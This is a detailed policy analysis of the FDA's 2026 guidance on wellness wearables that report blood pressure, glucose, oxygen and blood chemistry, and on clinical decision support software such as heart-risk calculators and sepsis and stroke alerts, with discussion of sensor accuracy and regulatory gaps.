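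The same limit applies to more ambitious features. *The wearable on your wrist can predict blood pressure crisis events* (Sarwar, 2026) describes research, publicized by the American Heart Association, suggesting that mass-market wearables can help predict episodes of dangerously high blood pressure up to three days ahead. If that holds up, it could be far more useful to a patient than a morning estimate shown alongside sleep data. A company would have to go to the FDA before selling such a feature, because a warning of a coming crisis is a medical alert even if the app words it gently.

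## Wearables that report blood glucose, oxygen and body chemistry

The wellness policy also covers sensors for blood glucose and blood oxygen, and one of the FDA's examples extends it to the salts, lactate and haemoglobin in an athlete's blood. The limits on what these products may claim and display are the same as for blood pressure. A product that meets all these limits can still need FDA review, because the policy applies only to products the agency considers low risk.

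### The low-risk test

A company has to answer three questions, and a single yes takes its product out of the policy:

1. Is the product invasive, meaning that it penetrates or pierces the skin or a mucous membrane?
2. Is it an implant?
3. Does it use a technology that could endanger people unless the FDA applies specific controls, as with lasers or radiation?

The FDA also recommends asking whether it actively regulates products of the same type. For example, companies can sell external penile rigidity devices without premarket notification, but the FDA does not consider them low risk because they must follow special controls that address tissue injury and infection. Even products in Class I, the least regulated device class, do not automatically count as low risk.

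None of these questions concerns the product's claim, so two products that promise much the same thing can get different answers.

| Wellness claim | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Better-looking skin | Mechanical exfoliator | Skin-rejuvenating laser, which can burn skin and eyes |
| A sharper mind | Video game | Device that stimulates the nerves electrically |
| Better athletic performance | Optical lactate sensor with validated values | Lactate test on blood from a vein |

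Congress did not write this test, and Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* points out that the 2016 exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software doesn't mention risk. A company that sells only software might therefore argue that the statute protects its product however risky the FDA considers it. Sensor makers can't make that argument because the exclusion doesn't cover hardware.

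### A glucose sensor with microneedles

Example 8 in the guidance is a wearable that estimates blood glucose so that people can see how different foods affect them. Its label tells people with diabetes or prediabetes not to use it. The FDA accepts this as a wellness claim, provided that the company has validated the glucose values. But the sensor's microneedles go through the stratum corneum, the thin layer of dead cells on the surface of the skin, and for that reason alone the product is not low risk. (The label also names a disease, which the FDA forbids elsewhere in the guidance. Presumably a warning to diabetics doesn't count.)

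McGuireWoods' *Signaling More Flexibility, FDA Says More Wearable Devices Qualify for General Wellness* wrongly advises that a glucose wearable can qualify as a general wellness product if it uses "minimally or non-invasive technology". A client who launched a microneedle patch on that advice would be selling an unauthorized medical device. Covington, another law firm, correctly notes that even minimally invasive products do not qualify. The FDA gives no example of a needle-free glucose wearable that qualifies, but it does list blood glucose among the measurements that a non-invasive wellness product may report.

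In September 2025 the FDA authorized Biolinq Shine, a prescription microneedle patch that measures glucose in adults who don't use insulin. Its seven tiny electrodes sit less deep in the skin than an ordinary glucose sensor, according to MedTech Dive. A light on the patch turns red when glucose is below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), blue from 70 to 180 and yellow above that. In Biolinq's test of 247 people, the light agreed with a laboratory analyser 73.9% of the time in the low range, 79.8% in the middle and 86.2% in the high range.

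The table of health risks in the FDA's order, available in Innolitics' *Biolinq Shine Autonomous Time-in-Range Microsensor* (2025), lists two: the patch may show the wrong glucose range, and the user may misunderstand what it shows. The table doesn't mention piercing the skin. Less than four months later, the FDA published guidance in which the needles are the only problem with a very similar product. Biolinq's patch is for managing a disease, so a wrong reading matters more, and ordinary device rules already cover matters such as sterile manufacture. But it is still strange that the FDA left wrong readings out of the later analysis.

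Companies can already sell skin-piercing sensors to healthy people if they get clearance first. Dexcom's Stelo is a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor that stays in the skin for up to 15 days and sends readings to a phone. The FDA cleared it for use without a prescription by adults in March 2024 and by children aged two and over in June 2026 (FDA, 2026). Its cleared uses include helping people understand how diet and exercise affect their glucose, which is nearly the same as the claim in Example 8. Participants in an earlier study reported local infection, skin irritation and pain, all mild.

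Clearance doesn't always take long once a product type is familiar. The FDA received another Stelo submission on April 24 and cleared it on May 21 (FDA, 2026), although a company with an entirely new sensor would need clinical studies first.

Stelo also complicates the question of whether the FDA actively regulates products of "the same type." If the type is any consumer product that measures glucose, the FDA clearly regulates it, and an optical glucose watch fails the test. If the type is optical glucose watches, the FDA has cleared none to compare. The FDA doesn't specify which it means, but it presumably intends the narrower meaning, since otherwise it would make no sense to list blood glucose as a permitted measurement.

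### How accurate needle-free sensors are

Researchers usually describe a glucose sensor's accuracy as the average percentage difference between its readings and reference readings. A sensor that shows 115 when the reference reading is 100 is off by 15%. *Real-World Evaluation of a Near-Infrared Spectroscopy–based Noninvasive Glucose Monitoring Device* (Amuedo, Enríquez Macías and colleagues, 2026) gives an average of about 9% for two widely used skin-piercing monitors, the FreeStyle Libre 2 and the Dexcom G6.

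A trial tested Glucube, a device that shines near-infrared light through a fingertip. Fifty-two adults with type 2 diabetes in Seville used it at home for three weeks and checked every reading with a finger prick. After calibration with ten finger pricks, Glucube's average error was about 16%, and 69.8% of its readings were within 20% of the reference (or within 20 mg/dL for values under 100). The international standard for finger-prick meters requires 95% of readings to be within 15% or 15 mg/dL.

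Glucube did worse at the extremes. Above 180 mg/dL, only half of its readings were within 20% of the finger-prick value. The main analysis left out eight pairs of readings in which the finger prick showed glucose below 70 mg/dL. In five of those, Glucube showed a normal or high value. Eight pairs is a tiny sample, but a person whose blood sugar is dropping needs to know. The maker's staff helped analyse the data, so the results are unlikely to understate the device's accuracy.

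A laser-based device does better. *Calibration and performance of a Raman-based device for non-invasive glucose monitoring* (Pors, Korzeniowska and colleagues, 2025) describes one that shines a laser at the base of the thumb and analyses the light that comes back. A little of that light returns at wavelengths that depend on the molecules it hit, so the device responds to glucose itself. In 50 people with type 2 diabetes, the average error was 12.8%, ranging from 7.1% for one person to 21.8% for another, but nobody's glucose fell low enough to test the device at low levels. The device is about the size of a thick paperback. The FDA's third question covers technology like its 300-milliwatt laser, so it would probably fail the low-risk test as well.

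In *A Flexible Wearable Glucose Sensor for Noninvasive Diabetes Screening*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a patch that draws fluid out through unbroken skin with a weak electric current. Its average error was 15.1% in 135 people, but 26.4% in people whose fasting glucose was in the diabetic range.

Skin-piercing glucose sensors lose some of their accuracy advantage in healthy people, the intended users of wellness products. *Advances in (Bio)Sensors for Physiological Monitoring* describes a test in which the FreeStyle Libre 2 had an average error of 12.9% in 44 healthy men. The figures below are only roughly comparable because the studies used different participants and reference methods.

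| Sensor | Average error | Would it pass the low-risk test? |
|---|---|---|
| FreeStyle Libre 2 | 9.2% | No, it pierces the skin |
| FreeStyle Libre 2 in healthy men | 12.9% | No, it pierces the skin |
| Laser at the base of the thumb | 12.8% | Probably not, because of the laser |
| Patch with electric current | 15.1% | Unclear |
| Near-infrared light through a fingertip | 16.3% | Probably |

The evidence for watches is much weaker than for these needle-free devices, none of which is a watch. *Non-Invasive Blood Glucose Monitoring Using Machine Learning and Optical Approaches* (Ahmed and Noury, 2026) reviewed 37 studies, 18 of which used the same kind of light signal that wristbands use to measure the pulse. Glucose absorbs very little light at the usual wavelengths, so the software is more likely to be detecting changes in blood volume and blood vessel tension, which only sometimes accompany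 changes in glucose.

Ahmed and Noury rated 23 of the 37 studies at high risk of "shortcut learning", in which a model relies on something other than what it is supposed to measure. In one study, body mass index tracked glucose more closely than any feature of the optical signal did. In another, a model trained on five people had a typical error of 14 mg/dL, which rose to between 25 and 69 mg/dL on new people. Only two studies included any real-time testing. Ahmed and Noury created the rating scale themselves, so the exact count warrants some caution. But they had already rejected 208 other studies for low quality, so the field as a whole is probably weaker than these 37 studies.

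As with the blood pressure band that only repeated its calibration, a glucose watch could pass a weak validation without measuring anything. If a watch that always shows 100 mg/dL were tested on healthy people whose true values are 90, 100, 110 and 120, it would miss by 11%, 0%, 9% and 17%. The average error of 9.2% is as good as the FreeStyle Libre 2's, but the watch would be useless for learning about food because it would show the same number after a salad and after a milkshake. Pors and colleagues avoided this problem by serving participants high-carbohydrate breakfasts and lunches and measuring every 15 minutes. The FDA doesn't require wellness companies to do anything similar.

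### Needles and wrong numbers

The FDA recognizes inaccuracy as a risk in Example 2, which covers software that logs workouts, but concludes that the technology is safe enough when the company makes no claims about disease. The reasoning seems to be that a needle can infect anyone, however the device is labeled, whereas a wrong number does harm only if somebody acts on it. A healthy person may give up a food unnecessarily because of a wrong glucose reading, but by this reasoning that isn't a matter for the FDA.

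Stelo's mild side effects do not show that needles are harmless, because its maker, Dexcom, has to follow the device rules on manufacturing. An obscure online seller with no quality system could do real harm with a batch of badly sterilized microneedles, so the FDA has a good reason to regulate the needles.

But this doesn't mean the number can be left to the company. A label that tells diabetics not to use a product works only on people who know they have diabetes. Xie and colleagues cite an estimate that roughly 43% of adults with the disease worldwide don't know they have it. One of these people might buy a glucose watch out of curiosity, see normal values and put off a blood test for years. Both the fingertip device and the electric patch were also less accurate at high glucose levels, the range this person would be in.

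Covington points out that a company must validate values that look like clinical ones but may not claim clinical accuracy. An honest company that has spent heavily on a good trial will therefore struggle to tell customers why its watch is better than a cheap one.

### The 2024 warning about watches and rings

In February 2024 the FDA told the public not to buy or use watches and rings advertised as measuring blood sugar without a needle or finger prick. The agency wrote in *Do Not Use Smartwatches or Smart Rings to Measure Blood Glucose Levels* (2024) that dozens of companies were making these devices and that it had authorized none of them. It feared that people with diabetes would trust a false reading and take too much insulin or another glucose-lowering drug, which can lead to confusion, coma or death within hours.

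The FDA did not withdraw or mention this warning in its January 2026 guidance. A lawyer could reconcile the two documents, because the warning is mostly about harm to people with diabetes and the wellness policy covers only products that are not intended for them. But the warning applies to every such watch and ring "regardless of manufacturer or brand", so a shopper who reads it won't guess that the FDA is now willing to leave some of them unregulated. Troutman's *FDA's 2026 Guidance on General Wellness Devices* recounts that the agency issued a similar notice about blood pressure wearables in 2025, saying that they "are not low risk". The FDA reversed that position in January 2026.

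The sellers that the FDA warned about in 2024 could use the guidance as instructions and remove any mention of managing diabetes, tell diabetics not to use the watch, and keep some in-house test results on file. The FDA could still object that the values are not validated, but it would first have to obtain the test results, which sellers don't have to submit.

Samsung had not launched blood sugar tracking on its watches by June, when Gonzales (2026), in *Samsung Galaxy Watch Blood Sugar Tracking*, described it as still a rumour.

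### Blood chemistry for elite athletes

Example 9 describes a wearable for elite athletes that reports the balance of electrolytes (salts such as sodium), lactate (which muscles produce during hard effort) and haemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen in the blood). The label limits it to exercise and fitness and disclaims any use in diagnosis. The FDA says it qualifies if the company has validated the values.

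The example is unclear. The product "displays values from cleared devices or ranges from the wearable's optical sensor". This may mean that the optical sensor shows only a range, such as "moderate" lactate, and that any exact figure has to come from a cleared device. The FDA then asks for "validated values" without explaining whether a range counts as one.

Today's wearables probably could not meet the condition. *Update on Patient Self-Testing with Portable and Wearable Devices* describes a study by Dun and colleagues, who tried to predict 44 blood measurements from skin temperature, heart rate, movement and the electrical activity of the skin. No prediction had a correlation of 0.5 or more with the laboratory result, and only those for haemoglobin and red blood cells exceeded 0.4. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so even 0.5 would leave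 three quarters of it unexplained. A sensor designed for haemoglobin might do better, but it would need to be much more accurate than these predictions to meet the condition.

Inaccurate readings can also harm athletes. A marathon runner who drinks too much water can dilute the sodium in her blood to a dangerous level, and a wearable that shows a normal electrolyte balance may encourage her to keep drinking. Another runner may keep training with anaemia because his watch shows enough haemoglobin.

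Chemical sensing may work better than sensing with light. *A fully integrated smart ring for daily biochemical monitoring* presents a research ring that draws out sweat by osmosis and measures glucose, lactate, ketones and other substances in it. Its glucose and ketone readings agreed strongly with commercial monitors. The ring doesn't pierce the skin, so a wellness version might pass the low-risk test. But in August the FDA (2026) authorized a wearable that tracks glucose and ketones in people with diabetes, which would again raise the question of what counts as "the same type."

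### Oxygen on a hike

Example 5 is a portable product that monitors pulse rate, oxygen saturation (the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen) or both during exercise and hiking. The FDA accepts it because the claim mentions no disease and the technology is physically safe. The other examples of products that report blood values include a reminder that the company must validate them, but this one doesn't. The general condition on validation should still apply, since doctors use the same percentage, but a company that read only this example could easily miss it.

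An oximeter shines red and infrared light into the body. Haemoglobin absorbs the two colours in different proportions depending on whether it is carrying oxygen, and the device calculates oxygen saturation from the ratio. Melanin, the pigment in skin, also absorbs light. Ahmed and Noury list it among the main sources of interference for optical glucose sensors. Oximeters have a similar problem and tend to read too high in people with dark skin.

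Suppose a hiker with dark skin has a true oxygen saturation of 84% at high altitude, but her watch shows 89%. She may keep climbing when she should go down. Checking again won't help much, because her skin pigment will also make the next reading too high.

The FDA doesn't tell wellness companies to test their sensors on a range of skin tones, although it recommends this in its draft for blood pressure devices that seek clearance. Without a requirement, researchers often don't do it. In the Seville trial, 47 of the 48 people in the main analysis were white, and Amuedo and colleagues did not record skin type. Pors and colleagues recorded skin type and found it "comforting" that darker skin had no strong effect on their laser's accuracy. But all 50 of their participants were white, only one had skin in the two darkest of the six standard categories, and errors tended to grow with darker skin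 (a correlation of 0.26, just short of statistical significance). A company could test a hiking oximeter on a similar group and believe it had validated the product for everyone.

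## A heart-risk calculator that gives a single answer

The FDA's other January guidance covers software for clinicians. One of its examples is a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks. The program uses the patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for brain natriuretic peptide (BNP), a hormone the heart releases under strain, and gives the clinician a single answer. In 2022 the FDA held that giving a single answer made such a program a medical device. It still holds that view, but in January 2026 it said it does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program like this one.

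It is a little strange that the list of inputs leaves out cholesterol and age. A real calculator would almost certainly use both, and age is usually the strongest predictor of heart disease. The omission doesn't seem to affect anything in the policy.

### Why a list passed and a single answer failed

Criterion 3 concerns software that supports or provides recommendations to a clinician. The FDA takes this to cover software that may "enhance, inform and/or influence" a decision, but not software meant to replace or direct the clinician's judgment. The agency also adds a more specific test that isn't in the statute, under which a program fails if it provides "a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive".

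Criterion 3 allows software to give a list of options. For example, a program that finds atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) in a patient's record meets the criterion if it ranks the possible treatments, but not if it names only one.

In 2022 the FDA gave automation bias as its reason, arguing that a clinician who sees one answer is more likely to accept it without checking other information than a clinician who sees several options. Software therefore failed the FDA's test if it produced a treatment plan for a specific patient, a message that the patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease, or a "risk probability or risk score for a specific disease or condition", which included the heart calculator.

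The worry about automation bias is reasonable, but lists are a weak remedy because a busy doctor may well treat the first item on a ranked list as the answer. At an FDA webinar in October 2022, a participant asked how many options a list needed and whether advice to do nothing could be one of them. Jessica Paulsen, an FDA official, replied that the agency had set no number, and that "do nothing" on its own sounded to her like a single specific output. So two options were enough, even if the second was a poor one.

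Developers complained that the FDA was making them build "artificial choice" into tools where clinical guidelines pointed to one best path, according to the law firm Frier Levitt. They found it hard to satisfy the FDA and follow good clinical practice at the same time, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The CDS Coalition, whose members include software developers and patient advocacy organizations, petitioned the agency to rescind the 2022 guidance. It accused the FDA of "flagrant" disregard for the law Congress had written, Fox reports in *CDS Coalition requests FDA rescind final decision support guidance*. Among other things, the coalition wanted the FDA to confirm that software could recommend a single diagnosis or treatment pathway, according to MedTech Dive. But Bayesian Health, which makes software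 to detect sepsis, said the clarity was helpful.

The legal complaint was that the FDA's test had no basis in the statute. King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* argued that software meets the third criterion as long as it supports or provides recommendations to a clinician, and that nothing in the statute excludes risk scores or single options. The FDA's best textual argument is that Congress wrote "recommendations", in the plural, and Covington thinks the agency put significant weight on this. The argument is weak because under the Dictionary Act, which governs how to read federal statutes, plural words normally include the singular.

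### The calculators the FDA already left alone

The 2022 position on risk scores was less strict than it looked. At the webinar, Sophia Bessias of Duke Health asked about two widely used scores: the ASCVD score, which estimates long-term risk of heart attack and stroke, and the Wells score, which estimates the chance of a blood clot in the lung. Paulsen replied that under a different FDA guidance, on mobile medical apps, the agency already exercised enforcement discretion for simple calculations that clinicians routinely use, such as a risk score from a clinical guideline.

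The FDA's *Digital Health Policy Navigator*, an online questionnaire for developers, gives examples of programs that calculate body mass index, the Apgar score for newborns and the Glasgow Coma Scale. The FDA compares such programs to paper charts and spreadsheets, and contrasts them with software that performs "patient-specific analysis" and gives a specific output. It says the latter is likely to be a focus of its oversight.

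So doctors weren't at risk of losing familiar calculators. The 2022 sentence mattered for scores too new or too complicated to count as simple and routine, such as one a company had built with machine learning from hospital records. Those scores gained the most in 2026 and also have the shortest track record.

### The 2026 exception

In January 2026 the FDA deleted the sentence about risk scores and its argument that a single output makes automation bias more likely. It did not say whether it still held that view. DLA Piper's *FDA updates its Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidances* (2026) notes that the agency now ties automation bias to how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is.

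The FDA kept the rule that software giving a specific output fails Criterion 3, with an exception for cases where "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. The exception does not make the software non-device CDS, but Faruq and Deoras confirmed at a March 2026 town hall that it covers a single risk score.

The FDA eased its position on one kind of program more than it did on risk scores. In the 2022 webinar, it said that a program that identified a specific chemotherapy drug from the patient's diagnosis and biopsy results was a device because it failed Criterion 3. The 2026 guidance adds an example of a program that uses the same kind of information to tell a clinician that a patient belongs to the group for which the FDA has approved a particular chemotherapy drug. The FDA says this program meets Criterion 3, so it isn't a device if it also meets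 Criterion 4.

The two programs do nearly the same thing, except that one names a drug for the patient and the other reports that the patient fits the drug's label. If their regulatory treatment depends on that difference in wording, some developers could rewrite a sentence on the screen to get a full exclusion, which is much more secure than enforcement discretion.

### Three versions of the calculator

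The heart calculator shows how much the other three criteria matter. The basic version fails only Criterion 3. The FDA also describes two versions it would still regulate, and the slides by Faruq and Deoras list the criterion each one fails.

Criterion 1 excludes software that analyses a signal from a blood-testing device, but the basic version passes because the FDA distinguishes that signal from the test result. A laboratory instrument produces a flash of light or an electrical response, and software that turns this into a BNP level is a device. Once the level is in the patient's record, it is medical information that other software may use. Similarly, a blood pressure reading from a clinic visit is medical information, but a continuous stream of readings is a pattern, and Criterion 1 excludes software that analyses patterns.

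Now suppose the company adds data on the patient's genetic variants that have no established relevance to heart risk. This version fails Criterion 1 because the FDA counts a file of genetic variants as a pattern, and it fails Criterion 2 because the evidence of relevance is missing.

Better evidence might not be enough to exempt the calculator from device regulation, because a program that reads the variant file would still be analysing a pattern. But the FDA accepts a program that takes a patient's BRCA1 status (BRCA1 is a gene linked to breast cancer) from the medical record and suggests extra screening. It therefore seems safer for a laboratory to interpret the genes and for the calculator to read the laboratory's conclusion.

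In the last version, the program uses the original four inputs but predicts the risk of an event in the next 24 hours. It fails Criterion 4 because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check the basis of the prediction. The inputs are ordinary, and the FDA regulates the program only because of what it predicts.

### What the other examples have in common

The FDA applies the same approach to six more programs, one of which drafts radiology reports. The slides by Faruq and Deoras cover the other five as follows.

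| Program the FDA leaves alone | Version it still regulates | Why the regulated version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Criterion 1 |
| Drafts a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment | Also analyses PET scans | Criterion 1 |
| Sorts patients with chronic low back pain into one care pathway, such as conservative treatment or a spine surgeon | Does this for acute back pain after an injury | Criterion 4 |
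| Suggests several diagnoses, or one if the others are highly improbable | Makes a definitive diagnosis from images or waveforms | Criterion 1, and it directs the clinician's judgment |
| Estimates the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in surgery or in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide urgent care | Criterion 4 |

Together, the examples imply that a program may give one answer if it works from facts that a clinician could read in the patient's notes, if nobody has to act on the answer at once, and if a clinician makes the final decision. Several include the phrase "reviewed, revised, and finalized" by a clinician, and a developer would be wise to include that step in the software as well as on the label.

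However, the examples don't illustrate the new condition. Across the seven programs, the FDA describes ten versions it would still regulate because of their inputs, their urgency or the finality of their answers. None of the reasons is that a second option would also have been appropriate.

### Who decides that there is only one option

Some of the programs the FDA leaves alone don't obviously satisfy the condition either. The plan for cognitive impairment takes account of the patient's preferences, so presumably more than one plan was medically acceptable. A patient with chronic back pain might reasonably try more physiotherapy or see a surgeon, and two good doctors could disagree about which should come first.

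The antibiotic program has the same problem. A woman with a simple bladder infection can often take any of several drugs, but if she is allergic to one and another recently failed to work, only one sensible choice may remain. The number of appropriate options depends on the patient, so a program that always names one drug will meet the FDA's condition for some patients but not others.

Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* (2026) offers a sensible reading of the policy, which is that the FDA still expects a list of the appropriate options but accepts that the list may have only one item. On this reading, a program that gives one recommendation when others are also appropriate remains a regulated device. The diagnosis program in the table fits this reading well, since it shows several possibilities for some patients and one for others. It is also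 the only example that gives anything like a standard for when one answer is enough, namely that the alternatives are "highly improbable".

A diagnosis program that always showed at least two possibilities could be non-device CDS. The FDA says the program in its example fails Criterion 3, apparently because it sometimes shows only one. So a developer who leaves out a diagnosis that makes no sense is in a weaker legal position than one who includes it, though the disadvantage is much smaller than it was in 2022.

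In practice the company decides first whether only one option is appropriate, and it doesn't have to tell anyone how it decided. Covington points out that the FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate", and Polsinelli's analysis in the National Law Review adds that the agency hasn't said how it will judge a company's claim. DLA Piper thinks developers may have to keep clinical evidence to support a single recommendation. A careful company would record which guideline and version it relied on, and why that guideline rules out the alternatives. It can also ask the FDA for an opinion before launch. But a company can skip these steps, and the FDA may not find out until something goes wrong.

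### How a probability can be a recommendation

The condition that "only one option is clinically appropriate" fits the heart calculator worst of all. It makes sense for a choice among antibiotics, but a risk of 12% isn't an option. The doctor still has to decide whether the patient should take a statin, stop smoking, have more tests or carry on as before. In that respect, the calculator directs the doctor's judgment less than a ranked list of drugs does, which the FDA accepts.

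In 2022, the FDA said that a risk score is a specific diagnostic output. This is partly right, because a score can determine a decision when the doctor follows a fixed rule. If a clinic offers statins to everyone whose ten-year risk is at least 10%, a score of 12% more or less determines the prescription. But the clinic chose that threshold and could change it without changing the software.

The FDA didn't adopt the simplest solution, which would be to say that a risk score supports a recommendation the doctor then makes. The statute covers software for "supporting or providing" recommendations, so the calculator would meet Criterion 3 under this reading.

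Instead the agency has adjusted the condition. When someone at the March town hall asked about risk scores, Deoras said that the policy applies "where providing a single risk score is clinically appropriate", according to the transcript by Faruq and Deoras. That is much easier to meet than the written condition, because a company has to show only that giving doctors a score is reasonable, which is true of nearly any score that works, rather than that every alternative is inappropriate. A developer will prefer the spoken version, but the FDA's guidance contains only the written one.

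### Between 24 hours and 90 days

The heart calculator predicts "future" events, but the FDA doesn't say how far in the future. The only clues are that the FDA would regulate a version that predicts events 24 hours ahead and does not regulate a transplant program that predicts 90 days ahead. Gonzalez and Newberger could not tell what period in between would be acceptable.

Even the lower figure is not a firm limit. Deoras said at the town hall that software predicting harm within 24 hours does not necessarily fail Criterion 4. Software can also fail the criterion when no time period is specified. One FDA example is a program that uses daily readings, such as those from a wearable, to predict whether a patient with heart failure will need to go into hospital. The FDA calls this time-critical but doesn't say how far ahead the program predicts.

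The FDA is asking how quickly the clinician has to decide, not how soon the event may happen. This is defensible, because a surgeon planning an operation for tomorrow may have all afternoon to study a prediction about the next 24 hours, while a patient may need treatment within minutes of a warning about next week. But a developer has to choose a prediction period when building the program, and can't know how every hospital will use it.

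Mark Sendak of Duke raised a related problem at the 2022 webinar. He said a developer can set the prediction period to be longer than the time a clinician needs to read the relevant literature, and asked whether the FDA had a number of hours or days in mind. Brendan O'Leary, an FDA official, said there was no single cutoff because it depended on the condition and the setting.

Suppose a company has a program that predicts heart attacks within 24 hours and retrains it to predict them within 30 days. Many of the same patients will probably get high scores, including some who will have a heart attack within a day. But a 30-day risk looks less urgent, so the clinician may wait until the next appointment. The longer period could make the program easier to sell without review and somewhat more dangerous for those patients.

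### Why the FDA kept its power over single answers

Gonzalez and Newberger say it isn't clear why the FDA chose enforcement discretion instead of announcing that it now reads Criterion 3 to allow a single recommendation. They think the outcome for developers is the same, but that enforcement discretion lets the FDA change its mind.

The FDA probably chose enforcement discretion over an exclusion mainly because it is much easier to undo. DLA Piper notes that the agency can withdraw the policy for one product or a whole category if it decides that device controls are needed. If a popular heart calculator turned out to miss half of the women at high risk, the FDA could act against that calculator and leave the rest alone.

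The policy may also give the FDA a legal advantage. The agency's reading of Criterion 3 is open to challenge, but a company that the FDA leaves alone has little reason to sue over it. By giving developers most of what they asked for, the policy makes it less likely that a court will ever reject that reading.

The outcome differs slightly for developers, because a hospital may use a risk calculator for ten years. If the FDA withdrew the policy in that time, a company that had never run a clinical study might have to run one while its product was in use.

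### How risk scores do in new populations

Gonzalez and Newberger generally favour lighter rules for low-risk software, but they worry that programs giving risk scores or likely diagnoses could harm patients if nobody has properly validated them. Their worry is reasonable, because even heart-risk scores, which are among the most carefully studied formulas in medicine, have given badly wrong estimates when doctors used them on people unlike those in the original data.

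The best-known early score came from Framingham, a town in Massachusetts. *Predictive accuracy of the Framingham coronary risk score in British men* (Brindle, Emberson and colleagues, 2003) tested it on 6,643 British men over ten years. The score predicted that 16.0% would have a coronary event, such as a heart attack, but 10.2% did, so it overestimated the risk by 57%.

An error of that size can easily change a decision. A man with a true ten-year risk of 7% would get a score of about 11%. The clinic that offers statins at 10% or above would prescribe them to him, even though his true risk is below its threshold.

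The error can go in either direction. In *The accuracy of the Framingham risk-score in different socioeconomic groups* (2005), Brindle and colleagues found that the score underestimated deaths from cardiovascular disease in two Scottish towns and was less accurate for manual workers than for others. Underestimating risk is the more dangerous error, as it is when a blood pressure band reads low.

Newer American equations similarly overestimated risk in the United States. *Accuracy of the Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Risk Equation in a Large Contemporary, Multiethnic Population* (Rana, Tabada and colleagues, 2016) tested the ASCVD equation on about 307,000 members of a Californian health plan. Only 1.85% of people with a predicted five-year risk of 5% or more had an event, as did 0.65% of those with a predicted risk between 2.5% and 3.75%. Better treatment since researchers collected the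 original data probably explains part of the gap. In 2023 the American Heart Association released new equations called PREVENT, based on more recent patients.

The Californian study also shows how a company could make a poor score look good. In pairs of one person who had an event and one who didn't, the equation gave the higher risk to the person who had the event about 74% of the time. A company could truthfully advertise that respectable result, but it measures only whether the score puts people in the right order. If every predicted risk were three times too high, the order and the 74% would stay the same, but doctors who relied on the predicted risks would treat far too many people.

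For software to meet Criterion 4, the FDA recommends that the maker describe the patients in its data and the results of its validation studies, so that clinicians can judge whether the score suits their own patients. But the FDA sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't require a test at a hospital that played no part in building the score. Researchers found the errors in the Framingham and ASCVD scores because the formulas were public and anyone with patient data could check them. A company can keep its formula secret and still qualify if it explains the basis of its recommendations well enough, but outside researchers would then find the score much harder to check.

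Without a calculator, doctors often guess, and a score that is 57% too high may still be better than a guess. FDA clearance wouldn't guarantee that the calculator worked equally well in Glasgow and San Francisco, but a reviewer could have asked where the company had tested it. Under the 2026 policy, the hospital that buys the software or the doctor who reads the score is left to ask.

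## Sepsis and stroke alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. At least 1.7 million American adults develop it each year and at least 350,000 of them die in hospital, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. But early signs such as fever and a fast heart rate are common in other illnesses, so many hospitals run software that searches patient records for signs of sepsis and alerts staff.

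Sepsis and stroke alerts remain under FDA oversight after the January 2026 changes. The agency's examples of devices still include software that detects a life-threatening condition, "such as stroke or sepsis", and alerts a clinician. This software may work from much the same record data as the heart-risk calculator that the agency now leaves alone, but it differs in urgency.

### Minutes to decide

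Two of the FDA's examples are stroke programs. One uses a radiologist's score of a head scan to indicate whether the doctor should start a particular drug. The other uses the radiologist's findings and other facts from admission to indicate whether the patient should go to a major stroke centre. Both meet Criterion 1 because they don't analyse the scan itself. The FDA still regulates them because they give a specific answer to support a time-critical decision.

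As with the 24-hour version of the heart calculator, the objection is that the clinician is unlikely to have time to check the basis for the advice, and this seems right. A doctor who doubts a ten-year heart risk can look up the formula before the next appointment, but a nurse who gets a sepsis alarm can't stop to read about how the company trained its model. She should examine the patient, but that tests the alarm's conclusion, while Criterion 4 is about its reasoning.

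The FDA's decision to regulate the program that predicts heart-failure admissions from daily readings is harder to defend, because the agency accepts as non-device CDS another program that uses daily data on a chronic illness. That program takes the average daily step count of a patient with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) and suggests follow-up options, such as an office visit or a chest scan.

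The heart-failure program predicts an emergency and gives one answer, while the COPD program lists options for a decision that can wait. A company might therefore keep its heart-failure algorithm, change the output to a list of follow-up options, and argue that nobody has to act on it quickly. The FDA has not ruled out this argument, though it might not accept it.

### When readings become a pattern

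Criterion 1 is also a problem for many hospital alarms because it excludes software that uses patterns or signals from a signal acquisition system (roughly, a sensor and electronics that measure the body for a medical purpose). The FDA defines a pattern as "multiple, sequential, or repeated measurements".

Taken literally, that definition would cover any two blood pressure readings. In 2026 the FDA added that occasional measurements, such as vital signs taken at separate clinic visits, generally don't make a pattern by themselves. It acknowledges a continuum between one sample and continuous sampling, and refers developers to its examples.

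| Data the software analyses | Does the FDA treat it as a pattern? |
|---|---|
| One laboratory glucose result | No |
| Vital signs from separate clinic visits | Generally no |
| Daily blood chemistry results in hospital | No |
| Daily heart rate, oxygen and blood pressure for heart failure | Apparently not |
| Several troponin results over 24 hours | Yes |
| Hourly oxygen and heart rate | Yes |
| Glucose monitor output every 30 minutes | Yes |
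| Five successive intervals between heartbeats | Yes |

The heart-failure program apparently meets Criterion 1, because the FDA doesn't cite that criterion against it and says readers can assume that an example meets any criterion it isn't said to fail. The limit on how often readings can be taken therefore seems to fall somewhere between daily and hourly. The case of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, suggests that even a few blood tests in one day can be too many.

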